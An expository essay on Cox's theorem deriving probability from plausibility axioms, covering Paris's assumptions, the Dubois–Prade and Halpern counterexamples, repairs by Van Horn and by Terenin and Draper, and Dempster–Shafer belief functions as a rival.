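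The proto-probabilities of a proposition and its denial may still not sum to 1. If a set of numbers obeys the product rule, so do their squares, cubes and any other positive power, and the rule for "and" alone doesn't determine which power makes the two sum to 1.

### What "not" adds

Negating a proposition twice gives the original proposition, so S(S(x)) = x, where S now acts on the proto-probabilities. Many functions satisfy this equation, but calculating another plausibility in two ways restricts S much more.

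Let y be the plausibility of rain, and x the plausibility of rain together with a forecast of rain. By the product rule, the plausibility of a forecast of rain, given rain, is x/y, so the plausibility of a forecast of a dry day, given rain, is S(x/y). By the product rule again, the plausibility of rain together with a forecast of a dry day is y × S(x/y).

The other calculation begins with the statement "it won't both rain and be forecast to rain", which has the value S(x). A dry day has the value S(y) and is one way for that statement to be true. Given the statement, then, a dry day has the value S(y)/S(x) and rain has the value S(S(y)/S(x)). Rain together with the statement is just rain with a dry forecast, so

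y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x))

We can check the equation against the walker's original table, from before the forecast, where y is 0.3 and x is 0.21. With S(x) = 1 − x, the left side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the right side is 0.79 × (1 − 0.7/0.79) = 0.09. This is also the table's value for rain with a dry forecast.

Jaynes, using a more symmetrical version of this equation, shows that the possible solutions all have the form

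S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m)

for some positive number m. This means that if one raises the proto-probabilities to the power m, the values for a proposition and its denial sum to 1. The product rule survives because it holds for every power. Van Horn finds the right power from a single value. There is exactly one plausibility that a proposition can share with its own denial, as heads does with tails, and he chooses the power that turns it into 1/2. Lemmas that he takes from Paris then show that S(x) = 1 − x is the only function left.

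Logic again gives the equations only for some values, since the two equations for S follow only where suitable propositions exist. Density and continuity extend them to the other values, while Cox assumed that they hold everywhere. Halpern found it hard to see the longer equation as a natural requirement. He also noted that nobody discussing Cox's results except Paris seemed to have mentioned it, although several had discussed associativity.

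Once "and" and "not" obey the usual rules, "or" follows, because "A or B" is the denial of "neither A nor B". Writing P for the final numbers, a few lines of algebra give

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B can't both be true, the last term is 0, and the formula becomes the addition axiom for probabilities. Most textbooks start from this axiom, whereas Jaynes is especially keen to present it as a consequence. It covers any finite number of alternatives. Terenin and Draper add an assumption about limits to extend it to an infinite list.

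### Paris's assumptions beside Cox's

Cox never listed all his assumptions in one place, which makes the theorem harder to check. Halpern quotes Paris as saying that Cox's proof "is not, perhaps, as rigorous as some pedants might prefer" and that it loses some of its attractiveness when one fills in the details. Paris's own proof adds five assumptions to the conditions on "not" and "and". Halpern labels these five Par1 to Par5.

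| | Paris | Cox |
|---|---|---|
| Par1 | Plausibilities range from 0 to 1. | He fixes no range in advance. |
| Par2 | On any supposition, what is impossible has plausibility 0 and what is certain has plausibility 1. | He derives fixed values for both and chooses the scale for convenience. |
| Par3 | S is decreasing: the more plausible a proposition is, the less plausible its denial. | S is twice differentiable. |
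| Par4 | F is continuous, and strictly increasing in each input when both are above 0. | F is twice differentiable, with a continuous second derivative. |
| Par5 | For any three numbers from 0 to 1, some chain of four nested sets has plausibilities as close to them as one likes. | F is associative for all values, and the equations for S hold for all values. |

Par1 and Par2 add little, since any other interval would work as well as 0 to 1. Paris and Cox differ less on Par3 and Par4 than the table suggests. Van Horn examined the appendix to Cox's article and found that the proof tacitly requires S and F to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, as well as smooth.

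The serious difference is in the last row. Halpern observes that Paris's proof uses density only to show that F is associative everywhere and that the two equations for S hold everywhere. One can therefore drop Par5 and assume those three things directly. The resulting theorem is correct and applies to finite sets, but it constrains F and S even at numbers that are not the plausibility of anything the reasoner considers. For the walker with four possible situations, this includes most numbers between 0 and 1. Halpern sees no reason to impose these constraints except that the equations provably hold for some of the values that do occur. The proof's validity does not show that rationality requires them.

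Short statements of the theorem tend to leave out this last row. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), for example, lists three assumptions: degrees of belief are real numbers, the system agrees with classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. The third is the idea behind the associativity argument. But these three assumptions alone are not enough to extend the argument from the values that occur to all values, or to rule out the function that returns the smaller of its inputs.

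### Probabilities on some scale

Paris's assumptions imply that there is a continuous, one-to-one function p that rescales the plausibilities Bel(V|U) so that the resulting numbers, p(Bel(V|U)), obey the rules of probability, including the product rule. The same p applies to every plausibility, conditional or not, whatever the subject. It also preserves order, so more plausible claims get higher probabilities.

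The walker who reports the squares of her credences shows how this works. After the forecast of rain, she reports 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for a dry day in place of 0.6 and 0.4, and her reports don't sum to 1. Her F is still ordinary multiplication, but her rule for denial is

S(x) = (1 − √x)²

S takes the square root of a plausibility, subtracts the root from 1, and squares the result. It turns 0.36 into 0.16 and 0.16 back into 0.36. This is Jaynes's formula with m equal to 1/2. On her scale, heads on a fair coin has plausibility 1/4, the only number that S leaves unchanged. Square roots recover her credences because the square root is the power that turns 1/4 into 1/2.

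She can also learn from the forecast without converting her plausibilities to probabilities. Before hearing it, she gave 0.21² = 0.0441 to rain and a forecast of rain together, and 0.35² = 0.1225 to a forecast of rain. After hearing a forecast of rain, she divides the first number by the second to get 0.36, her new plausibility for rain. Only her rule for "or" looks strange. If two propositions can't both be true and have plausibilities x and y, she gives (√x + √y)² to their disjunction.

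Other scales hide the multiplication better. Suppose she thinks in odds, so that a probability of 0.3 becomes 3/7. Denial turns odds of *a* into 1/*a*, and the rule for "and" is

F(a, b) = ab / (1 + a + b)

This does not look like multiplication, but odds of 3/7 for rain and of 7/3 for a rain forecast given rain combine to 21/79, which is a probability of 0.21, as in her table. (Certainty has infinite odds, so strictly she must first map the scale to a finite range, for example with the arctangent, which Van Horn mentions.) *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* describes the theorem's uniqueness as holding "up to a constant exponent". An exponent is the only freedom left once F is multiplication, but a reasoner's original scale can differ from probability by much more than that, as odds do.

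We can fairly call all these reasoners probabilistic because the rescaling loses no information. Anyone who knows the walker's scale can convert her reports into credences and back. Whatever the evidence, she ranks propositions by plausibility in the same order as someone who reports 0.6 and 0.4. Cox thought that choosing another scale amounted to adopting a different symbol for probability, and he wanted principles of inference that hold on every scale, as Carnot's principle in thermodynamics holds on every temperature scale.

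An interpreter can't choose the walker's credences freely either, because under Paris's assumptions only one rescaling turns her numbers into probabilities. Any second rescaling would have to preserve the product rule, which makes it a power of the first, and only an exponent of 1 keeps the probabilities of a proposition and its denial summing to 1. Her 0.36 for rain can therefore only mean a credence of 0.6. Anyone who uses her numbers has to convert them first, since a calculation of expected utility that took 0.36 as the probability of rain would use the wrong weight.

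## Do the counterexamples defeat the theorem, and can it be repaired?

Two published counterexamples satisfy neither Paris's density assumption nor Cox's assumption that his equations hold for all numbers. In one, the reasoner's grades of plausibility are too coarse. In the other, her numbers differ from ordinary probabilities by less than a computer would normally detect.

### A gambler with three grades

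The older example comes from the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. Halpern reports that in 1990 they described a plausibility function on a finite set of possibilities that meets both of Cox's central conditions, with F(x, y) = min(x, y) and S(x) = 1 − x, but cannot be rescaled into a probability function.

A gambler about to roll a die could use a simple function of this kind, with only three grades of plausibility: 0 for what is impossible, 1 for what is certain, and 1/2 for everything else. She gives 1/2 to "six", to "five or six" and to "anything but a one". If a statement has plausibility 1/2, so does its negation, so S(x) = 1 − x works. For "and", she takes the smaller number. "Five or six" has plausibility 1/2, and so does "six" given "five or six", so "six" gets 1/2 as well. If a rescaling replaced 1/2 with some probability p, the product rule would require p = p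 × p. Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation, and she already uses those for the impossible and the certain, so no rescaling can turn her plausibilities into probabilities.

Cox's smoothness assumptions exclude the minimum function, because it has a kink wherever its two inputs are equal. But they don't exclude the gambler, because she uses F at only six pairs of numbers, and many smooth functions give the right values at all six. The requirement that F be strictly increasing does exclude her, because it makes F(1/2, 1/2) smaller than F(1, 1/2). In terms of the die, "six" must be less plausible than "five or six", and she rates them equal.

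Aczél's version of the theorem excludes the gambler in another way. He required the plausibility of "A or B", when A and B can't both be true, to depend only on the plausibilities of A and of B. The gambler violates this requirement because she gives 1/2 to "five", to "six" and to "five or six", but also gives 1/2 to "odd" and to "even", and 1 to "odd or even".

### Halpern's twelve situations

Halpern wanted a counterexample that satisfied all these conditions. His reasoner considers twelve possible situations, w1 to w12, in four groups of three, and gives each situation a weight.

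| Group | Situations | Weights | All multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | w1, w2, w3 | 3, 2, 6 | 1 |
| B | w4, w5, w6 | 5, 6, 8 | 10^4 |
| C | w7, w8, w9 | 3, 8, 8 | 10^8 |
| D | w10, w11, w12 | 3, 2, 14 | 10^18 |

She normally takes the plausibility of V given U to be V's share of the weight in U. If she always did this, she would have ordinary conditional probabilities. But whenever her background information leaves all three members of group D open, she first moves a tiny amount of weight, δ × 10^18, from w10 to w11.

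Each group fixes one value of F:

- In group A, w1 has 3/5 of the weight of the pair {w1, w2}, the pair has 5/11 of the group's weight, and w1 has 3/11 of it. So F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11.
- In group B, w4 has 5/11 of {w4, w5}, and that pair has 11/19 of the group. So F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19.
- In group C, w7 has 3/11 of {w7, w8}, and that pair has 11/19 of the group. So F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.
- In group D, w10 has 3/5 of {w10, w11}, since the exception doesn't apply once w12 is ruled out. The pair has 5/19 of the group, since the moved weight stays inside the pair. But w10 alone has only (3 − δ)/19 of the group. So F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

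Now combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in the two possible orders:

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

The results differ, so F isn't associative. If a rescaling into probabilities existed, F would be multiplication on another scale, and multiplication is associative. Therefore no such rescaling exists.

Cox's argument from logic doesn't show that she is inconsistent, because it applies only when the three numbers link four nested sets. She has 3/5 next to 5/11 in group A, and 5/11 next to 11/19 in group B, but no chain of propositions contains all three numbers. She never gives one proposition two different plausibilities on the same information.

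A smooth F can still fit all her judgments, because there are only finitely many of them. Halpern shows that no pair of inputs requires two different outputs, and he makes δ small enough that larger inputs still go with larger outputs. A smooth rising surface can then be fitted through these points, just as a smooth rising curve can be drawn through any finite row of rising dots. The resulting F is infinitely differentiable, strictly increasing when its inputs are above 0, and unaffected by their order. Her S is 1 − x, and she adds the plausibilities of exclusive alternatives, so she also meets Aczél's condition for "or". The version of the theorem that Horvitz and colleagues used in 1986 to compare formalisms required only that F and S be continuous and strictly monotonic, so the example refutes it. With small changes, the example also refutes a theorem of Terrence Fine's about reasoners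 who rank propositions without using numbers.

On any single supposition, her plausibilities satisfy all three probability axioms without rescaling, but she violates the product rule, which connects one supposition with another. Given group D, she assigns w10 a plausibility of (3 − δ)/19 and the pair {w10, w11} a plausibility of 5/19. By the product rule, w10's plausibility given the pair should then be (3 − δ)/5, but she assigns it 3/5. Her credences at any one moment are therefore still probabilities, but they lack the relation to her conditional credences that updating depends on.

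The break is also tiny. Given groups A and D together, the set {w2, w10} has very slightly more than 3/19 of the weight. Halpern's proof requires this share to stay above 3/19, so δ must be less than 5/(19 × 10^18), or about 2.6 × 10^−19. A computer using standard double-precision arithmetic would store 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 as the same number. Halpern says the exact weights aren't important, and other weights might permit a larger δ. But he conjectures that every plausibility function meeting Cox's conditions is "close" to one that can be rescaled into a probability function, though he doesn't define closeness.

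### Had Cox already dealt with it?

Halpern first presented the example at a conference in 1996, as a counterexample to Cox's theorem. Snow (1998) replied in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* that Cox had made an assumption that rules out the example. When the journal version appeared, Snow (1999) wrote in *Cox's Theorem*, a message to an academic mailing list, that the assumption is on page 6 of the 1946 article, in the second column, immediately after equation (8). He wrote because other scholars had criticised a colleague of his for relying on the theorem, and he didn't want a proved result to remain "under an unwarranted cloud".

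Halpern (1999), in *Re: Cox's Theorem*, said he was embarrassed to admit that Snow was right, but he thought the correction affected neither his results nor their interpretation. He wrote that nobody doubted that some assumptions are strong enough to force plausibilities to be probabilities. He had since listed several sets of such assumptions but found none of them compelling.

Three days later, Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, took this as an acknowledgment that there had been no counterexample to a theorem of Cox's. He said that Cox's 1978 article omits the assumption because it states explicitly what range and density of values plausibilities can take, which makes the assumption unnecessary. His larger complaint was that Cox's followers had turned Cox's work into a law obliging everyone to hold a single probability distribution. He compared reading Cox through them to "studying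 Aristotle by reading Ayn Rand". Van Horn (1999), in *Re: counterexample to cox*, replied that Cox's own opinions were beside the point and that he found Jaynes's version of the argument very convincing. Halpern (1999), in a reply also titled *Re: counterexample to cox*, agreed about Cox's opinions but did not find Jaynes's version as convincing. He insisted that anyone who uses such an argument must list its assumptions carefully, though he also called himself "a fan of probability".

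Snow was right about the history, because Cox stated the assumption that Halpern's reasoner violates in 1946. The reasoner is therefore a counterexample only to versions of the theorem that leave it out. But Halpern has the stronger argument about what the reasoner ought to believe. Under Cox's assumption, she must give up her opinion about w10 only because F has to be associative at 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Those values never form a chain in her problem, and Halpern saw no good reason to accept that kind of requirement.

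### Giving the reasoner more to think about

A better reason to change her opinion would be a chain of propositions that does contain the three numbers. Adding irrelevant propositions, such as propositions about fair coin tosses, can supply this chain. Halpern proves that if her plausibilities can be extended to a larger set of situations on which Paris's assumptions hold, including density, then her original plausibilities are probabilities on some scale. The statistician Leonard Savage used a similar extension in 1954 to justify one of his axioms about preference.

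Halpern's counterexample can fail if his reasoner also considers five coin tosses, which have 32 possible outcomes. Suppose she finds the outcomes equally plausible and still adds the plausibilities of exclusive alternatives, so that any 3 outcomes have a plausibility of 3/5 given a set of 5 that contains them. Now take a set of 19 outcomes, a subset of 11 of those, a subset of 5 of those, and a subset of 3 of those. The plausibilities of each subset given the set before it are 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. Combining these in either order gives 3/19, the plausibility of the last set given the first. If she uses the same F for coins as for everything else, then (3 − δ)/19 must equal 3/19, so δ must be 0.

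Finitely many fair coins would not exclude a similar function with irrational proportions, because their outcomes could never reproduce those proportions exactly. A proof that excludes every such function this way needs an unlimited supply of coins. The reasoner must then have plausibilities for infinitely many events that don't interest her, and these plausibilities must satisfy all of Paris's assumptions.

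Halpern's other repair keeps every problem finite. He applies one plausibility function to many separate problems, with the same F and S in all of them. Only the collection as a whole has to satisfy the density condition. The twelve situations can be one problem and the five coins another. He thought this was perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem. It fits the approach of Jaynes, who wanted to start every calculation from a finite set and allowed infinite sets only as limits. Using the same F and S throughout is also plausible, because if 1/2 expresses the same strength of belief about coins as about the weather, we would expect it to combine with other numbers in the same way.

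I think this is a modest demand on someone who reasons about many subjects, since she would otherwise have to explain why two numbers combine differently depending on the subject. But the collection must still contain infinitely many problems, and no reasoner with finitely many grades can meet the density requirement. The gambler could consider every problem in the collection and answer "merely possible" to nearly all of them.

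Halpern also mentions a conjecture by his colleague Nir Friedman that would avoid both coins and collections. Friedman suggested that it might be enough to forbid ties, so that no two different pairs of proposition and background have the same plausibility, apart from trivial cases. Halpern's example does depend on ties, since 3/5 has to appear in both group A and group D. But the condition is far too restrictive, because it would also forbid judging two faces of a die equally likely.

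### Van Horn's theorem of 2017

In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), Van Horn drops F and S. He starts from ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", in which a premise either settles a question or leaves it open. He asks how to add intermediate degrees of plausibility without losing certain features of that logic, and imposes four requirements.

1. Logically equivalent premises, and questions that are equivalent given the premise, yield the same plausibility.
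2. Defining a new term doesn't change the plausibility of anything that doesn't use the term.
3. Adding irrelevant information, meaning a consistent statement that shares no terms with the question or the premise, changes nothing.
4. If the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Van Horn first introduces and removes definitions to show that any question can be restated as "Is one of the first *m* of these *n* exclusive possibilities true?", where *n* counts the cases the premise allows and *m* counts those in which the answer is yes. For "five or six" on a die, *m* is 2 and *n* is 6. He then shows that the plausibility depends only on the ratio of *m* to *n*. If we ask about the first of three exclusive possibilities, and then add the irrelevant information that some coin will land either heads or tails, there are six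 cases instead of three, and two of them are favourable. The third requirement says that irrelevant information doesn't change the plausibility, so 1 case in 3 is as plausible as 2 in 6. Finally, the fourth requirement gives different ratios different plausibilities, because "one of the first two" implies "one of the first three" but not the reverse. The plausibilities therefore correspond to the fractions from 0 to 1, and the rules of probability follow by counting cases.

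Van Horn doesn't assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two can be compared. He also proves that the four requirements are consistent with one another. The gambler's three grades appear in his paper as a "too-simple" plausibility function, which satisfies the first three requirements but violates the fourth.

He drops the density assumption, but something close to it follows from his other assumptions. His language has unlimited terms, so it contains chains of propositions, each implying the next, that are longer than any finite list of plausibility values. The fourth requirement gives every proposition in a chain a different plausibility, so there must be infinitely many values.

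The theorem also proves much more than Cox's does, which is its main drawback. If the premise states only that exactly one of twelve situations is actual, each has a probability of 1/12. Halpern's unequal weights are allowed only if the premise distinguishes finer cases in those proportions, and no count of finer cases yields both 3/5 and (3 − δ)/5 for w10 given the pair. Cox left such values open, and fixing them has large consequences for priors. Van Horn also requires all relevant information to be written into the premise as a formula. He doesn't settle whether a vague sense that two things tend to go together can be written that way.

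Van Horn says that Halpern's counterexample presumes a different plausibility function for every problem. This is true, but Halpern hardly overlooked it, since he proposed using a single function for all problems as a repair in the same article.

### Terenin and Draper's repeated events

Terenin and Draper keep F and S and replace density with a requirement about repeated situations. If a reasoner's plausibilities satisfy the other axioms for some situation, they must also satisfy them for independent copies of it, with F combining plausibilities across the copies.

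This rules out Halpern's reasoner without any coins. Suppose she has three independent copies of her problem, with the first in {w10, w11}, the second in {w4, w5}, and the third somewhere in group B. She can narrow the third copy down to {w4, w5}, with a plausibility of 11/19, then the second to w4, with 5/11, and then the first to w10, with 3/5. The three numbers link four nested propositions, so δ has to be 0. Copies can link *any* three plausibilities in this way, whether the original set is finite or infinite. Terenin and Draper wanted one theorem to cover both a pair of dice and the infinite spaces of functions used in some Bayesian statistics, and they argue that no earlier proof did so.

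Cox had hoped to justify probability without appealing to repeated events, and this repair reintroduces them. Terenin and Draper acknowledge that they have borrowed the central idea of frequentism. The reasoner only has to imagine the repetitions, so she can still assign a probability to tomorrow's weather, but she must have opinions about imaginary independent copies of tomorrow.

The repair also has a gap. Terenin and Draper say they prove that F is strictly increasing and so need not assume it. But the gambler appears to satisfy all five of their axioms, and her grades still can't be rescaled into probabilities. With two independent rolls, she grades "six and then six" as merely possible, which matches the minimum of 1/2 and 1/2, and her rules for "and" and "not" work as well for two rolls as for one. Their version therefore seems to need strict increase as an additional assumption. For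 reasoners who satisfy it, the copies play the role that density played in Paris's proof.

### What LessWrong members said in 2021

In 2021 a LessWrong user asked what Halpern's example meant for Jaynes's view of probability. One member answered that the theorem can fail only when the problem has very few "bits of randomness", as when it has a handful of discrete variables. With many bits, he thought, the theorem would hold at least approximately under reasonable smoothness assumptions, though he said he hadn't checked the details.

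The details mostly support his argument. Suppose a reasoner treats all N outcomes of *n* coin tosses as equally plausible, where N = 2^*n*, and gives *k* out of *m* outcomes a plausibility of *k*/*m*. Then F(*k*/*m*, *m*/N) = *k*/N, which is exactly the product of the two inputs. These input pairs form a grid, and because F is increasing, its value at any other pair x and y must lie between its values at the surrounding grid points. Rounding x and y down and then up to the grid shows that F(x, y) is always within 2/N of x × y. With twenty tosses, that is about two parts in a million. If the reasoner uses the same F for the weather, she must also multiply plausibilities there, to within the same error.

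This result needs less than the LessWrong member supposed, because it doesn't require F to be smooth. Smoothness in Cox's sense wouldn't have helped, since Halpern's F is already infinitely differentiable. The result relies on a limit on how much F can vary between neighbouring points, which he later said was what he had in mind. An increasing function has such a limit automatically.

The approximation is weakest for surprising evidence. If the reasoner gave some event a plausibility of one in a million, an error of two in a million is larger than that plausibility, so the bound does not limit what she may conclude if the event happens. Each additional toss halves the error, and forty tosses would be more than enough for this case.

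Another member argued that Halpern's example depends on a sparsity that real reasoners don't have, because they can consider any proposition about the world. He would use Van Horn's theorem for finite problems. He is right about propositions, since anyone who can think about twelve situations can also think about five coins. But having many propositions doesn't guarantee having many grades. The gambler can consider as many propositions as anyone, and people who sort claims into "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" resemble her more than they resemble Halpern's reasoner. Computers also have finitely many grades, but enough for the approximate argument to apply. Van Horn's theorem reaches the same rules for finite problems, but its requirements also fix the numbers, so it is more than a repaired version of Cox's theorem.

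In his second article, Halpern stated conditions under which the theorem holds, but he called them all "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". A third reply therefore overstated his result when it said that the article had solved the difficulties he had raised.

### Does the theorem cover a die?

Cox's original 1946 theorem covers a six-sided die, since someone who gives each face 1/6 satisfies its assumptions with F(x, y) = x × y and S(x) = 1 − x. A 2025 complaint that the theorem doesn't cover even this case is true of Paris's version instead.

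Cox's extra assumption isn't needed for a fair die. Suppose a reasoner treats the faces alike, so that a proposition's plausibility depends only on how many faces are still possible and how many of those would make it true. Suppose also that impossibility and certainty have their usual values, that F is strictly increasing for inputs above 0, and that S is strictly decreasing. Then she cannot find 2 faces in 6 more plausible than 1 in 3.

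If she found 2 in 6 more plausible than 1 in 3, then by S she would find 4 in 6 less plausible than 2 in 3. She must also find 2 in 4 and 1 in 2 equally plausible, because each is as plausible as its own denial, and a decreasing S leaves only one number unchanged. Combining that number with the plausibility of 4 in 6 gives the plausibility of 2 in 6, and combining it with the plausibility of 2 in 3 gives the plausibility of 1 in 3. Since F is increasing, 2 in 6 must be *less* plausible than 1 in 3, which contradicts the supposition. The opposite supposition fails in the same way, so the two are equal. Similar steps put all the other fractions in their usual order, and her plausibilities can then be rescaled into the ordinary probabilities for a fair die. Halpern's example shows that a failure is possible with twelve unequal situations, but it gives no reason to expect one in every small problem.

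### Which versions of the claim survive

The counterexamples don't affect Van Horn's LessWrong post, because it lists density among the theorem's conditions. Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of the theorem from 2008 is also true if the constraints he left unnamed include density or one of its substitutes. Otherwise it is false, however much smoothness they require.

His next step, that anything that isn't Bayesian must fail a test of coherency, is harder to defend. Halpern's reasoner isn't exactly Bayesian, but the only test she fails concerns numbers that never occur together in her problem. The gambler fails only a requirement to make finer distinctions than she does. Someone who gives the same proposition two different plausibilities is incoherent, but it would be odd to call Halpern's reasoner or the gambler incoherent in that sense.

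The approximate version is the most useful for actual reasoners because it doesn't require infinitely many propositions or grades of plausibility. A person who judges coin tosses in the usual way, and combines all her plausibilities by a single increasing rule, has to follow the product rule almost exactly about everything else. A critic who rejects that conclusion has to reject either the single rule or the fine-grained numbers.

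## Must a coherent reasoner accept the theorem's premises?

Someone who accepts the proof of Cox's theorem can still avoid its conclusion by rejecting a premise. Some premises would be strange to reject, but a reasoner can deny without contradiction that one number represents each plausibility.

### One number for each proposition

Van Horn, who defends this premise, calls it arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesian reasoning and its rivals. Real numbers come in order, so a reasoner who gives every proposition one number has a view about how any two of them compare. She finds one more plausible than the other, or finds them equal. (A gap in a ranking of propositions by plausibility is different from a gap in a ranking of outcomes by preference.)

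In Dempster–Shafer theory, a reasoner distributes a total weight of 1, and she may put weight on a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Her belief in a proposition is the total weight on sets whose members all make it true. An upper number is the total weight on sets with at least one member that makes it true, which equals 1 minus her belief in the denial. The two numbers can differ, but if she puts weight only on single possibilities, they coincide and are ordinary probabilities. Probability theory is therefore a special case, as *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) points out.

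Suppose she knows only that a coin will land heads or tails. She puts all her weight on the two outcomes together. Someone then tosses the coin out of her sight, and a witness reports heads. She thinks there is a 60% chance that he saw the coin properly, and that otherwise his report is worthless. She moves 0.6 of her weight to heads and leaves 0.4 on the two outcomes together.

| Proposition | Belief | Upper number |
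|---|---|---|
| Heads, untested coin | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, untested coin | 0 | 1 |
| Heads, after the witness's report | 0.6 | 1 |
| Tails, after the witness's report | 0 | 0.4 |
| Heads, a coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A contradiction | 0 | 0 |

Her beliefs about the untested coin break Cox's condition on "not". Her belief is 0 in both tails and its denial, heads. Her belief in a contradiction is also 0, but her belief in the denial of a contradiction is 1. No function S can turn 0 into both 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Its premises exclude systems like hers without giving an argument against them. She does have a definite rule for "not" if the rule may use both numbers. If a proposition has belief *b* and upper number *u*, its denial has belief 1 − *u* and upper number 1 − *b*.

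A reasoner can reject Cox's premises without being muddled, though people who cite the theorem often imply otherwise. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper about proof in court, uses Cox's result to connect jurors' comparisons of rival stories with probabilities. It presents this connection as following from the requirement that jurors' judgments avoid "contradiction, order dependence, and incoherence". But a juror who weighed testimony using Dempster–Shafer theory would not contradict herself, and she could combine independent reports in any order with the same result. She would be incoherent only if incoherence were defined as breaking one of Cox's conditions.

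In a mailing-list exchange in 1999, Van Horn argued that logic requires the condition on "not" because exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so any evidence for A is evidence against "not A". He thought a person could raise her belief in A without lowering her belief in "not A" only if she allowed that both might be true. Philippe Smets, who had developed a version of Dempster–Shafer theory, asked in reply whether Van Horn had read about that theory or about possibility theory, which also represents belief with two numbers.

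The witness example illustrates Smets's point. The witness's report raises the reasoner's belief in heads from 0 to 0.6 and leaves her belief in tails at 0. She doesn't think the coin could land both ways, so the report also counts against tails, by lowering its upper number from 1 to 0.4. Van Horn's argument shows that evidence for heads must change her attitude to tails in some way, but not that a single number can describe that attitude. In his 2003 guide, Van Horn accepted that the condition on "not" and the single-number premise must be accepted or rejected together.

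Bayesians have a better defence. Glenn Shafer, one of the theory's founders, wanted the second number partly to separate ignorance from known chances, but a Bayesian can do this with single numbers, by having credences about a coin's bias as well as about its next toss. At first she gives heads a credence of 1/2 for both the untested coin and the fair one. If she starts by treating every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely, then after ten heads in a row she gives its next toss an 11/12 chance of heads. After the same run from the coin she knows to be fair, she stays at 1/2.

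Assigning equal probabilities to express ignorance works best when the possibilities are symmetrical. Shafer's example is whether there are living beings in orbit around the star Sirius. Someone with no idea might give life a probability of 1/2. But if she lists three possibilities (life, planets without life, no planets) and treats them equally, she gives it 1/3. Van Horn replies that these answers express different information, because only someone who knows that life needs planets would draw up the second list. That removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't determine which number to use. A person with the same knowledge could divide her credence evenly between planets and no planets, then divide the planets half evenly between life and no life, which gives 1/4. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many ways to represent ignorance and no general agreement on which to use. The Dempster–Shafer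 reasoner gives life a belief of 0 and an upper number of 1 however she lists the possibilities.

The strongest defence is Van Horn's theorem of 2017, which derives single numbers and comparability instead of assuming them. A Dempster–Shafer reasoner who knows nothing about a die breaks one of its requirements. She gives both "six" and "five or six" a belief of 0 and an upper number of 1. Her pairs of numbers are equivalent to the gambler's three grades. Van Horn requires "six" to be strictly less plausible, because it implies "five or six" but not the reverse. This requirement has some merit, since a free ticket that pays on five or six is plainly better than one that pays only on six, yet she gives both outcomes the same numbers.

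When Van Horn presented the result on LessWrong, a reader objected that the requirement is strong because it gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. In the discussion of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn asked what basis anyone could have for assigning zero to a world that her information doesn't rule out. This is a good answer to someone who assigns zero probability. But the Dempster–Shafer reasoner can say that she rules out nothing, which is why her upper numbers are all 1, and that she has no evidence favouring the extra case. She can also use logic, rather than her numbers, to rank the two tickets.

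She may also reject Van Horn's demand that people write all their relevant information into the premise as a formula. To express a 60% chance of rain, the premise can distinguish five finer cases, with rain in three of them. *Has Van Horn fixed Cox's theorem*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks whether this demand is too restrictive, since people seem able to have consistent probabilities that don't start from equally probable basic propositions. Van Horn's paper shows that formulas with finer cases can approximate many such probabilities. Such formulas can also describe a coin of unknown bias by treating each possible bias as a separate case. But counting the cases then fixes a probability for every bias, and someone with an untested coin may say that she has no evidence for those probabilities.

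People's beliefs also may not have numerical values. Davis points out that subjects in psychology experiments will readily give a number between 0 and 1 when asked, but the number may have little to do with their state of mind before the question, and a different procedure will produce a different number. This matters for anyone who uses the theorem to describe people, but less for Jaynes, who wrote about how a robot should reason, because a robot's designer can give it whatever numbers he likes.

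David Chapman, a critic of strong Bayesianism, writes on Meaningness that successful applications of alternatives to probability theory seem rare or non-existent, though he bases this on casual reading and claims no expertise in the field. He thinks that when probability theory fails, the alternatives fail too and add complexity. The question isn't closed, since statisticians are still developing methods based on belief functions. Usefulness is an empirical reason to prefer probabilities, which a better-performing rival would overturn, and it doesn't make a person's refusal to give a single number a logical error.

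The premises also include classical logic, in which every proposition is true or false. The philosopher Mark Colyvan questions this in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* and concludes that the theorem doesn't establish probability as the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. If Jim is five feet eleven, a person may know his exact height and still not want to call "Jim is tall" true or false. Van Horn excludes such statements from his system and suggests reasoning about "Mary said that Jim is tall" instead. Classical logic is a reasonable assumption for most questions about the weather or a medical treatment, but people can reject it for vague statements without reasoning badly.

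### What a conjunction depends on

Cox's condition on "and" makes the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Jaynes gave an intuitive reason for this. "A and B" can be true only if B is true, so the plausibility of B matters. If B is true, the conjunction still requires A to be true, so the plausibility of A given B matters too. If B is false, the conjunction is false whether or not A is true, so nothing else seems to be needed.

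He supported this with an argument by elimination and left the tedious part to a book by the engineer Myron Tribus. The four obvious candidates for the inputs are the plausibilities of A, of B, of A given B, and of B given A, and one can test each combination of them against simple cases. For example, the combination of A given B with B given A fails when A and B are both "it rains". Each input is then certainty, because rain is certain given rain, but the output must be the plausibility of rain. The same two inputs would have to produce a different output for a proposition with a different plausibility.

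Writers disagree about how many combinations can be eliminated. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* reports that every combination except Cox's pair conflicts with the basic desiderata. Van Horn's eliminations left three others. Tribus had argued that two of these lead to plausibilities conditional on a contradiction, which have no definite value. Van Horn found this unconvincing, since one can choose a value for those cases.

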